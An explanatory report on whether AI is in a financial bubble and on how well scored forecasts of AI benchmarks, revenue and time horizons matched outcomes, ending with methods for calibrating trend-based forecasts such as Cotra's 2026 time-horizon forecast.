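Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, has criticised the AI boom for years on both technical and financial grounds, which are easy to confuse. In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (2023), he made the financial argument that investors were valuing companies as if they would create trillion-dollar markets, while generative AI revenue was reportedly only hundreds of millions of dollars. Marcus allowed that revenue could grow a thousandfold but thought it speculative to count on that.

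In a newer version of the bubble argument, AI could work well for its users and still disappoint shareholders. Ma (2026), in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, reports that Marcus compares the big AI spenders to airlines, which are known for fierce competition, high costs and thin margins. Airlines changed the world, but most of the benefit went to passengers rather than shareholders.

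AI companies seem exposed to this danger. The typical leader on the ECI has held first place for only about seven weeks, so customers can soon get similar quality elsewhere and bargain over the price. Suppose AI companies together sell $1 trillion of services a year, and investors value them at 25 times their yearly profit. At a 30% profit margin they would be worth $7.5 trillion, but at a 5% margin they would be worth $1.25 trillion while selling the same services.

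Rapid progress can make this worse by shortening the time companies have to earn back what they have spent on chips. A company that spends $100 billion on chips and wants a 10% return must earn $26 billion a year from them, after running costs, if they stay useful for five years. If better chips make them obsolete in three, it must earn $40 billion a year.

Debt adds to the danger because lenders' losses can spread through banks and pension funds, whereas shareholders in a failed company lose what they invested. Fund managers most often named the bonds of AI hyperscalers when asked where the next credit crisis was most likely to start.

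### The case against Marcus

Revenue has grown much faster than Marcus thought it prudent to expect. OpenAI alone reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with the hundreds of millions rumoured for the whole industry in 2023. This shows that customers will pay for AI on a large scale, but it doesn't settle the question of profit, because costs have grown too.

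The airline comparison may also be wrong. An airline seat is much the same on any carrier, whereas a slightly better model may be worth a lot to a company that uses it for difficult work. Customers who have built their systems around one supplier can't always switch easily. And even if competition keeps AI developers' profits low, their suppliers may do well, as Nvidia has for years. Marcus's argument therefore applies more to companies that sell interchangeable models than to those that control something scarce.

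Marcus's technical predictions have done worse. *Govern or Be Governed* (Zuckerman, 2025) records an October 2025 talk in which Marcus said people had assumed chatbots would improve, but those who had studied the technology knew better. The best ECI score has risen by about 24 points since then. Marcus also writes that AI could someday be a trillion-dollar market, but only with a different and more reliable kind of system. Reliability is still a weakness, though models of the same general kind have kept getting more reliable.

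A person can accept either argument without the other. After GPT-5's disappointing reception, press coverage treated them as one. In *‘It’s almost tragic’*, Lichtenberg (2025) described the backlash as validating Marcus, and cited both OpenAI's botched release and a survey in which 95% of companies' AI pilot projects had failed to pay off. The release was evidence about the newest model, while the survey measured what companies had gained from older ones. The article also quotes Sam Altman as saying that in bubbles "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth".

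| Claim | What it concerns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI of the current kind will not become reliable (Marcus) | Capability | A continued fall in error rates without a new kind of system |
| The big AI spenders will have margins like airlines' (Marcus) | Profit | Several years of high margins despite close rivals |
| Companies are overinvesting (fund managers) | Profit | Earnings that cover the full cost of the data centres |
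| Demand for AI chips is not falling (Ellerbroek) | Sales | Falling orders at Nvidia and its rivals together |

### Has the bubble burst?

*Is the AI industry in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests treating the bubble as burst if shares in a chosen group of companies, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, fall by a set percentage and stay down for a set time. With a threshold of 50% for a year, the dot-com crash easily qualifies. The fall of autumn 2026 can't qualify before autumn 2027, because shares must stay down for a full year. Huxiu's article puts Nvidia's loss of market value at 46% in seven weeks. That would be close to the threshold if exchange data confirm it, but the test applies to the whole group of companies.

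Even a fall in prices that passed the test would not prove that they had been too high, because a rise in interest rates can halve the price of a company that investors had valued sensibly. To show that there was a bubble, we would have to compare the old prices with the earnings that followed, and for AI that will take years.

A crash could also slow AI progress by leaving companies less money for computing power. The effect would be delayed, because companies would first finish the data centres they had already paid for. Observers might then see progress slow a year or two after share prices fell and conclude that investors had noticed a technical limit early, even though the investors had helped to cause the slowdown.

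## What scored forecasts show about the direction of the error

Since 2022, researchers have collected thousands of forecasts about AI that give a number and a date. These are easier to check and show what people expected more precisely than share prices or headlines do. Most forecasts of test scores and revenue turned out too low. Forecasts about AI's role in work and society have a more mixed record, and the people who run AI companies made some of the worst overestimates.

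### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with what happened. Superforecasters (people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their forecasts of six months as six to 18 months.

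| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

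Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, yet AI passed both figures at least a year early. Results for three other forecasts stayed within the range Todd had given. One of those forecasts, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, may still prove too high. Revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.8-fold in 2025. At that pace, $100 billion in July would become roughly $190 billion to $220 billion by the end of December, and December's reports of stagnating growth at OpenAI make even that less likely.

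Forecasters did worst on mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly from a belief that finding a new proof would be much harder for AI than solving a difficult problem with a known answer. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who expected it, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

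### Why the forecasts were too slow

In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the old one, which was sensible. Over 18 months, a time horizon grows 71-fold if it doubles every 89 days and sevenfold if it doubles every 196 days. Someone who couldn't choose between these rates might have forecast 22-fold growth, about three times too low if the fast trend continued and three times too high if the slow one returned. A miss of that size is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement.

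Todd's other error was to think in percentage points. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Measured by the odds of success, the gap between his 32% forecast for FrontierMath and the actual 94% is five doublings.

A forecaster who avoided both errors would still have predicted too low a score. If the odds had doubled every 3.6 months after December 2025, when the score was 40%, the score would have reached 79% by September 2026. It reached 94%, so it rose faster than the recent trend in time horizons would have suggested.

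Many other forecasters seem to have relied on the old trend even in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey of April 20 to May 11, 2026, which gave a starting figure of 1.5 hours for the time horizon at 80% success. The third column of the table gives the doubling time needed to reach each group's forecast from 1.5 hours on April 20.

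| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Doubling time this implies | Median year for an eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days | 2028 |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 255 days | 2037 |

All three doubling times are longer than the 196 days that METR had estimated for the whole period since 2019, and about twice the recent figure of 3.6 months. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That passed the public's forecast for December and nearly reached the other two. (Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, the month in which Anthropic announced Mythos.)

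The eight-hour forecasts are lower still. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only one and a quarter doublings, but the median expert allowed at least three years for it. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. This looks like trend damping, though the survey can't show whether the experts had a specific reason to expect a slowdown.

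### Superforecasters, experts and the public

Todd's ranking of the groups matches the results of an earlier, more formal test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled, including four about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

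| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the experts' forecasts made this set of results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. This ratio overstates the evidence that the experts understood AI better, because multiplying assumes that the four results are independent. The same advances in language models produced all of them, so they are closer to one test than to four.

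The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, weapons and climate technology. An educated sample of the public did much worse and would have ranked around the third percentile of the tournament's participants. Superforecasters' usual caution helps with rare events and slow-moving quantities, but it led them to underestimate AI progress.

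A computer rule that extended the current trend beat the typical participant and did at least as well as the participants' combined median. The institute points out that such rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events. The result suggests that people often add little when they depart from a trend line, but it doesn't prove that extending the line is the best way to forecast AI.

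The institute's expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025, made similar errors. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys of its 339 experts. The median expert forecast a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then, a level that AI passed four years early. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

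A later survey, from November and December 2025, asked about the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert forecast a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. However, a reader's comment on the article explains that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the score could only move in large jumps.

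By spring 2026 the panel had begun to adjust. Its members rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose the most, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters were also now the most optimistic of the three groups about time horizons. Todd's ranking may not hold beyond the period it describes.

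Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen both expected AI to take longer to match superforecasters than it did, though Cowen was only slightly off. In October 2025, in a podcast discussed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, Silver predicted it would take 10 to 15 years and Cowen predicted one or two. By July 2026, AI had roughly caught up on the institute's own test, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

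### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

People who believed in rapid progress made better forecasts of the benchmarks. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI and two other groups scored 421 people's forecasts of AI's results for 2025. Most of these people found the survey through X or an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

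| Question | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
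| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

Their forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Months later, Todd expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than this group had expected for the end of 2025. But belief in an early arrival of general AI was no guarantee of accuracy within the group. Those who expected it by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. (Ajeya Cotra came third overall and still underestimated progress in a later forecast.)

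Epoch AI found the revenue error the most striking. Part of it came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the true figure gives $19.2 billion, far below $30.4 billion. Measured in doublings, the revenue forecast was too low by 0.9 doublings of revenue, and the Cybench forecast was too low by 1.5 doublings of the odds. The revenue error looks larger partly because revenue has no maximum, while a test score can't go above 100%.

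The group overestimated public concern about technology threefold. It also misjudged some of the risks. OpenAI rated how dangerous its models were, and the median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many respondents doubted that a model could invent a new threat, but the rating could also rise if a model gave novices enough help with a known one.

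### Anthropic's survey of expectations

People can also agree about what AI does now and still expect very different futures. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees surveyed had similar views of AI's present abilities.

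| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Average share of their work time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

The first and third rows are consistent with the public extending the curve in a straight line and the staff extending it as an exponential. The last row, which covers the present and includes only those adults who use AI at work, suggests another explanation. The staff already save more time with AI, perhaps because they have more practice or because programming suits AI better than most jobs do. When Sacher and colleagues entered each group's answers into an economic model, the median result for US growth in 2030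 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Differing beliefs about time saved explained more of that gap than anything else.

Among both the staff and the public, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. The groups differ in their beliefs about AI rather than in their theories of the economy. Nobody can score these answers until 2030. The staff know more about unreleased models than the public does, but they also have a financial interest in rapid progress and work among people who expect it.

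### AI 2027 ran ahead of events

The best-known overestimate is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might automate programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with the results. They estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change expected within a year would take about 18 months. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. A later review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave a range of 70% to 90%.

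The figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped them by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. A simple average over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The result for time horizons varies even more, depending on which forecast curve is used for comparison. METR's measurements at 80% success rose at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the forecasters had meant to publish. But because of an error, their original chart showed a steeper curve, and the measurements rose at only 0.66 times the pace of that one.

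Some predictions were clearly too fast. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, when the actual score was 74.5%. Epoch's 421 forecasters also overestimated this benchmark. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for its leading company, but OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The scenario underestimated revenue by more in 2026. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion.

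A pace below 100% delays the scenario but doesn't rule it out. The scenario places the step from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after April 2025. Dividing those figures by 0.65 puts the step between late 2027 and mid-2029. At a 75% pace, it would fall between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their own adjusted estimate is later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030. All these dates assume that the later steps follow as the scenario describes, and scoring the 2025 predictions doesn't test that assumption.

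### Promises by company leaders

Company leaders have a worse record when they name a date. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked only one as correct. That prediction, which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had defended in a bet, was that AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce.

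Five predictions are too few to give a meaningful success rate, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing ones. Its verdicts also depend on how it turns a remark into a testable claim. It marks Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged a similar passage in their own scenario, which had AI systems functioning more like employees in 2025, to be "fairly accurate". They had reason to be generous to their own work, but both claims are also worded loosely enough for people to disagree about whether they came true.

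The fourth miss depends heavily on how the forecast is tested. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site judges this by the number of radiologists in the United States, which grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth is a good reason to reject Hinton's career advice, but it is much weaker evidence about whether software could read scans as well as a radiologist by 2021, since hospitals might keep hiring radiologists for other reasons.

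A larger collection would not help much if many of its promises had no recorded outcome. If a list held 200 promises, gave outcomes for only 100 and marked 20 as kept on time, the success rate would be 10% when counting every promise but 20% when counting only those with an outcome.

### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The most serious criticism that forecasts overestimate the pace of AI progress concerns real work. In November 2026 Naam compared benchmark-based forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI. Naam converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon at 80% success. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

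Naam also estimated the horizon of the best model available on September 1 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which works out to about nine. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than in either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while work inside a company is messier.

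Critics have raised three objections, which Naam lists in an addendum. One is that some of the companies' tasks were impossible for anybody, perhaps because the instructions were wrong or some information was missing. Impossible tasks do far more damage to an 80% horizon than one might expect. If a share u of tasks is impossible, METR's formula becomes

P(success) = (1 − u) × σ(b × (log h − log t))

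If a share u of tasks is impossible, a model must succeed on the possible ones with odds of 0.8 / (0.2 − u) to succeed on 80% of all tasks. The required odds are 4 to 1 if no tasks are impossible and 80 to 1 if 19% are. The table shows how much impossible tasks shorten the measured horizons, assuming they are equally common at every length and the 80% horizon would otherwise be a fifth of the 50% horizon.

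| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon is too short by a factor of | 50% horizon is too short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 32 | 1.7 |

Impossible tasks could account for nearly the whole gap at OpenAI, but only if they made up almost a fifth of all tasks. If they made up 10%, a gap of about 15-fold would remain. A comparison at 50% success would help to show how much of the gap they explain, because impossible tasks hardly affect it. They can't explain why OpenAI's horizon grew slowly unless they became more common between June and October.

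A second objection is that the Epoch index is the wrong starting point. Its conversion into hours may well give figures that are too high. METR measured a 50% horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in November, which suggests an 80% horizon of around eight hours, less than a third of Naam's 26.7 for September. But eight hours is still 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The index would have to be wrong by about 20 points, or nearly a year and a half of progress, to remove a 33-fold gap.

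The last objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, in which case their data understate what the best AI can do. Such a lead can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare benchmark and internal results for the same models. It matters more for forecasts of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by five points on the index, equivalent to little more than one doubling of the horizon. Anthropic's lead in research could be larger, but outsiders can't check. Naam complains that Anthropic has published much less internal data than OpenAI and that it made METR redact the strongest evidence from a report on how far Claude speeds up AI research.

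Naam's comparison therefore gives good reason to doubt that a model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks can do a week of ordinary research work. The evidence of slower growth is weaker, because it covers one company over four months. If later evidence confirms it, forecasts that assume a constant gap between benchmarks and real work will overestimate how fast AI improves at real work, even if every benchmark forecast is correct.

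### Benchmarks, revenue and wider effects

These results suggest that people tend to underestimate benchmark scores and revenue, and overestimate AI's use and its effects on society. Older forecasts partly fit this pattern. In 2023 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy published an analysis of 69 settled questions about AI on the forecasting website Metaculus. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers, and perhaps economic measures such as the value of technology companies. The 69 forecasts showed no overall bias because the errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

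But some of those measures had little to do with AI progress. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and another counted papers in a six-month period, which depends on when conferences set their deadlines. The 2022 tournament allows a clearer comparison with another technology. Its experts expected machines to be capturing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and its superforecasters expected 320,000, but the real figure was 10,000. The forecasters who underestimated AI progress had greatly overestimated the growth of carbon capture, which needed factories and paying customers.

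The pattern does not hold for AI's use at work. Most forecasters expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. Most also correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now. The clear overestimates of wider effects are the forecasts about radiologists, agents in the workforce and the public's concern about technology. The first two came from famous individuals, and the third came from a group that worried about AI more than most people do. On this evidence, the direction of the error depends on who makes the forecast as well as on its subject.

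Expert forecasts of AI capability have not always been too slow. "Through a Glass Darkly", in *Asterisk*, reviewed a six-year-old survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and called their overall timing "just right". Most of the forecasts Todd reviewed were made soon after progress sped up, and a single change of pace can make hundreds of forecasts wrong in the same direction.

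The wording of a question can also distort the results. The expert panel's first report gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress, but the question had asked which scenario panel members would choose in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader pointed out the error and the institute revised its text.

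Underestimates are also easier to find because reviewers can confirm them before the forecast date. Suppose someone forecasts two milestones for the end of 2028, and one arrives two years early and the other two years late. A reviewer at the end of 2026 can already count the first forecast as too slow, but can't count the second as too fast until 2029. Todd could mark the FrontierMath forecast as a miss in October, but can't score the $225 billion revenue forecast until the end of the year. Similarly, 134 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament were still open when the institute published its scores, and the next large group comes due in 2030.

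## Methods for keeping expectations calibrated

Many published AI forecasts took years to score, but anyone can test their own expectations every few months. The forecaster chooses a measure with room to grow, plots it on a suitable scale, fits a trend, and writes down a range for the next release before it appears. When the result arrives, they compare it with that range instead of with the publicity, revise their expectations in proportion to the evidence, and record a score. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026 is a good example to work through because Cotra published the numbers and reasoning, then publicly revised them seven weeks later.

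### Choosing what to forecast

A test can track progress only while the best models still fail a good part of it. Cotra expected METR's 50% time horizon to reach about 24 hours. But METR's longest tasks at the time took people about 30 hours, and METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The test therefore couldn't reliably measure most of the range Cotra thought likely. It helps to decide in advance which test to use next if models outgrow the first one.

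Time horizons and revenue are best plotted on a logarithmic axis, and test scores on a log-odds scale. Steady progress then appears as a straight line, and its slope can be stated as a doubling time.

The forecast should also name the version of the test. When METR expanded its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and an early GPT-4's fell by 35%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed. Someone who combined figures from both versions could have mistaken the change in tasks for faster progress.

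A forecast of AI's time horizon is hard to prove wrong unless it specifies the kind of task and the success rate, because the horizon depends heavily on both. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, 50% horizons would reach years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but that 90% horizons on the same tasks would be only hours or days.

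### How far to trust a trend line

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far off a projected trend is likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average step plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year permanently shifts the path. If a forecaster estimates the average step from m past steps and projects it τ steps ahead, then

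variance of the error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of one year's shock. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from misjudging the average step, an error that repeats with every step ahead. The two terms are equal when someone projects a trend as far forward as the data go back.

| Steps ahead | Typical error with 5 past steps | Typical error with 20 past steps |
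|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1σ | 1.0σ |
| 5 | 3.2σ | 2.5σ |
| 10 | 5.5σ | 3.9σ |
| 20 | 10.0σ | 6.3σ |

If the forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same data, the variance grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five past steps.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. For each past year, they used only the previous five steps to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

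The formula assumed that each year's shock was independent of the last. In the data, a surprisingly good year tended to precede another good one, and a version of the formula that allows for this matched the errors well. Beyond about 11 years, progress was slightly slower than the trends implied, though few records were long enough to test this. The measured errors include those from trends that broke during the period.

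Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correction, their formula would have given about 1%.

Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest in the collection, by an average of 57% a year, and a typical year's change departed from that average by a factor of 2.3. If the same relationship between speed and unpredictability held for a time horizon that doubles every seven months, a forecast one year ahead would typically be off by a factor of about 2.5. This estimate is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates beyond the range of the data and a time horizon isn't a cost.

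Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 steps they tried. Choosing how much past data to use is harder for AI because the pace changed in 2024. A trend fitted to data since 2019 includes years of slower growth, while one fitted to data since 2024 relies on few models.

### Cotra's forecast of January 2026

On January 14, 2026, METR's longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

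Two trends were plausible. Over the 13 months after the release of Opus 4.5, doubling every seven months would turn five hours into about 18, and doubling every 3.6 months would turn them into about 61. Cotra started from the slower trend and raised the median because growth might have sped up.

Cotra's median was a reasonable compromise, but the range was narrow. It implies a typical error of a factor of 1.8, less than the 2.5 suggested by the record of other technologies. If the upper half of the range follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of more than 61 hours was only about 6%. Yet horizons on METR's old tasks had doubled every 109 days (3.6 months) since 2024. A forecaster who took that faster trend seriously would have widened the range to include it.

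Cotra published a forecast only for the end of the year, but the same trends also give predictions for the next release. When Opus 4.6 came out, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the slower trend predicted 6.4 hours and the faster one 8.1. These predictions differ by a third of a doubling, while METR's interval for Opus 4.5 spanned about two doublings. Anyone who wrote down both predictions beforehand could have seen that the next result probably wouldn't show which trend was right.

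### What the February result was worth

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Both trends had predicted less, so the result was a surprise. It favours the faster trend only to the extent that the faster trend predicted it better than the slower one did.

On a logarithmic scale, 12 hours is 0.91 doublings above the slower trend's prediction and 0.57 above the faster one's. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard deviations wide, which makes the standard deviation of the measurement 0.93 doublings. If the errors follow a normal curve, the result is more likely under the faster trend by a factor of

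exp((0.91² − 0.57²) / (2 × 0.93²)) ≈ 1.3

Someone who had thought the two trends equally likely should therefore have raised their probability for the faster one from 50% to 57%. The interval is narrower below 12 hours than above, and using only the lower half raises the odds to about 2 to 1, or 67%. In either case, they should not have become much more confident in the faster trend.

Measurement problems weaken the evidence further. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first put the figure at about 14.5 hours and corrected it in March. The correction was nearly as large as the gap between the two trends' predictions. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that METR's scoring had counted as successes, across the models tested. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times makes the intervals 14% wider.

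The same reasoning shows how far to move the estimate of the current level. If leading models usually scatter around the trend by s and a measurement is uncertain by e, the new estimate should move from the prediction towards the measurement by a fraction

s² / (s² + e²)

If s is 0.4 doublings and e is 0.93, the fraction is 16%. Someone who believed in the faster trend would then raise their estimate for Opus 4.6 from 8.1 hours to 8.6, and their end-of-year forecast from 61 hours to 65.

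### Why Cotra expected more than 100 hours

On March 5, Cotra wrote that the January forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every 3.6 months gives a similar result, 96 hours, but Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally and also relied on other evidence.

Some of the evidence came from individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Outside METR's tests, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had moved a large computer game to a new platform, work that would take people weeks or months. With ten months left in the year, Cotra found it hard to believe that agents would end it failing half of all 24-hour tasks.

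The outside projects deserve somewhat less weight as evidence because they had unusually precise specifications, their results were imperfect, and people tend to publicise successes. Cotra accounted for the precise specifications by treating such work as a separate category, in which time horizons might already exceed 100 hours.

Another argument was that long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share the repair of a single bug, but a team can split a month-long project into parts and often works faster that way. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to do projects of any length, with some copies managing others. Cotra doubted this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Even so, the argument gave a reason to think that horizons could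 lengthen faster than before.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours on METR's new tasks. By then, the slower trend from January had reached about 16 hours and the faster one about 50. If this measurement is as uncertain as February's, it favours the faster trend by about 2.5 to 1. If the two measurements are also independent, combining this ratio with February's 1.3 to 1 would move someone from even odds to 77% confidence in the faster trend.

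The faster trend would take the horizon from 40 hours in November to about 52 by December 31. The January median would then be one doubling too low, and the March figure about one doubling too high. Claude Fable 5.2 could still change this conclusion, because it scored five points above GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which suggests a horizon of around 95 hours at the usual conversion. Because of METR's move to new tasks, nobody can settle the original forecast exactly as Cotra stated it.

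### Mixing scenarios

If either the 18-hour or the 61-hour trend continues, 33 hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is one of the less likely results. A forecaster who can't choose between the two may still be tempted to name a figure in between, as Todd often did.

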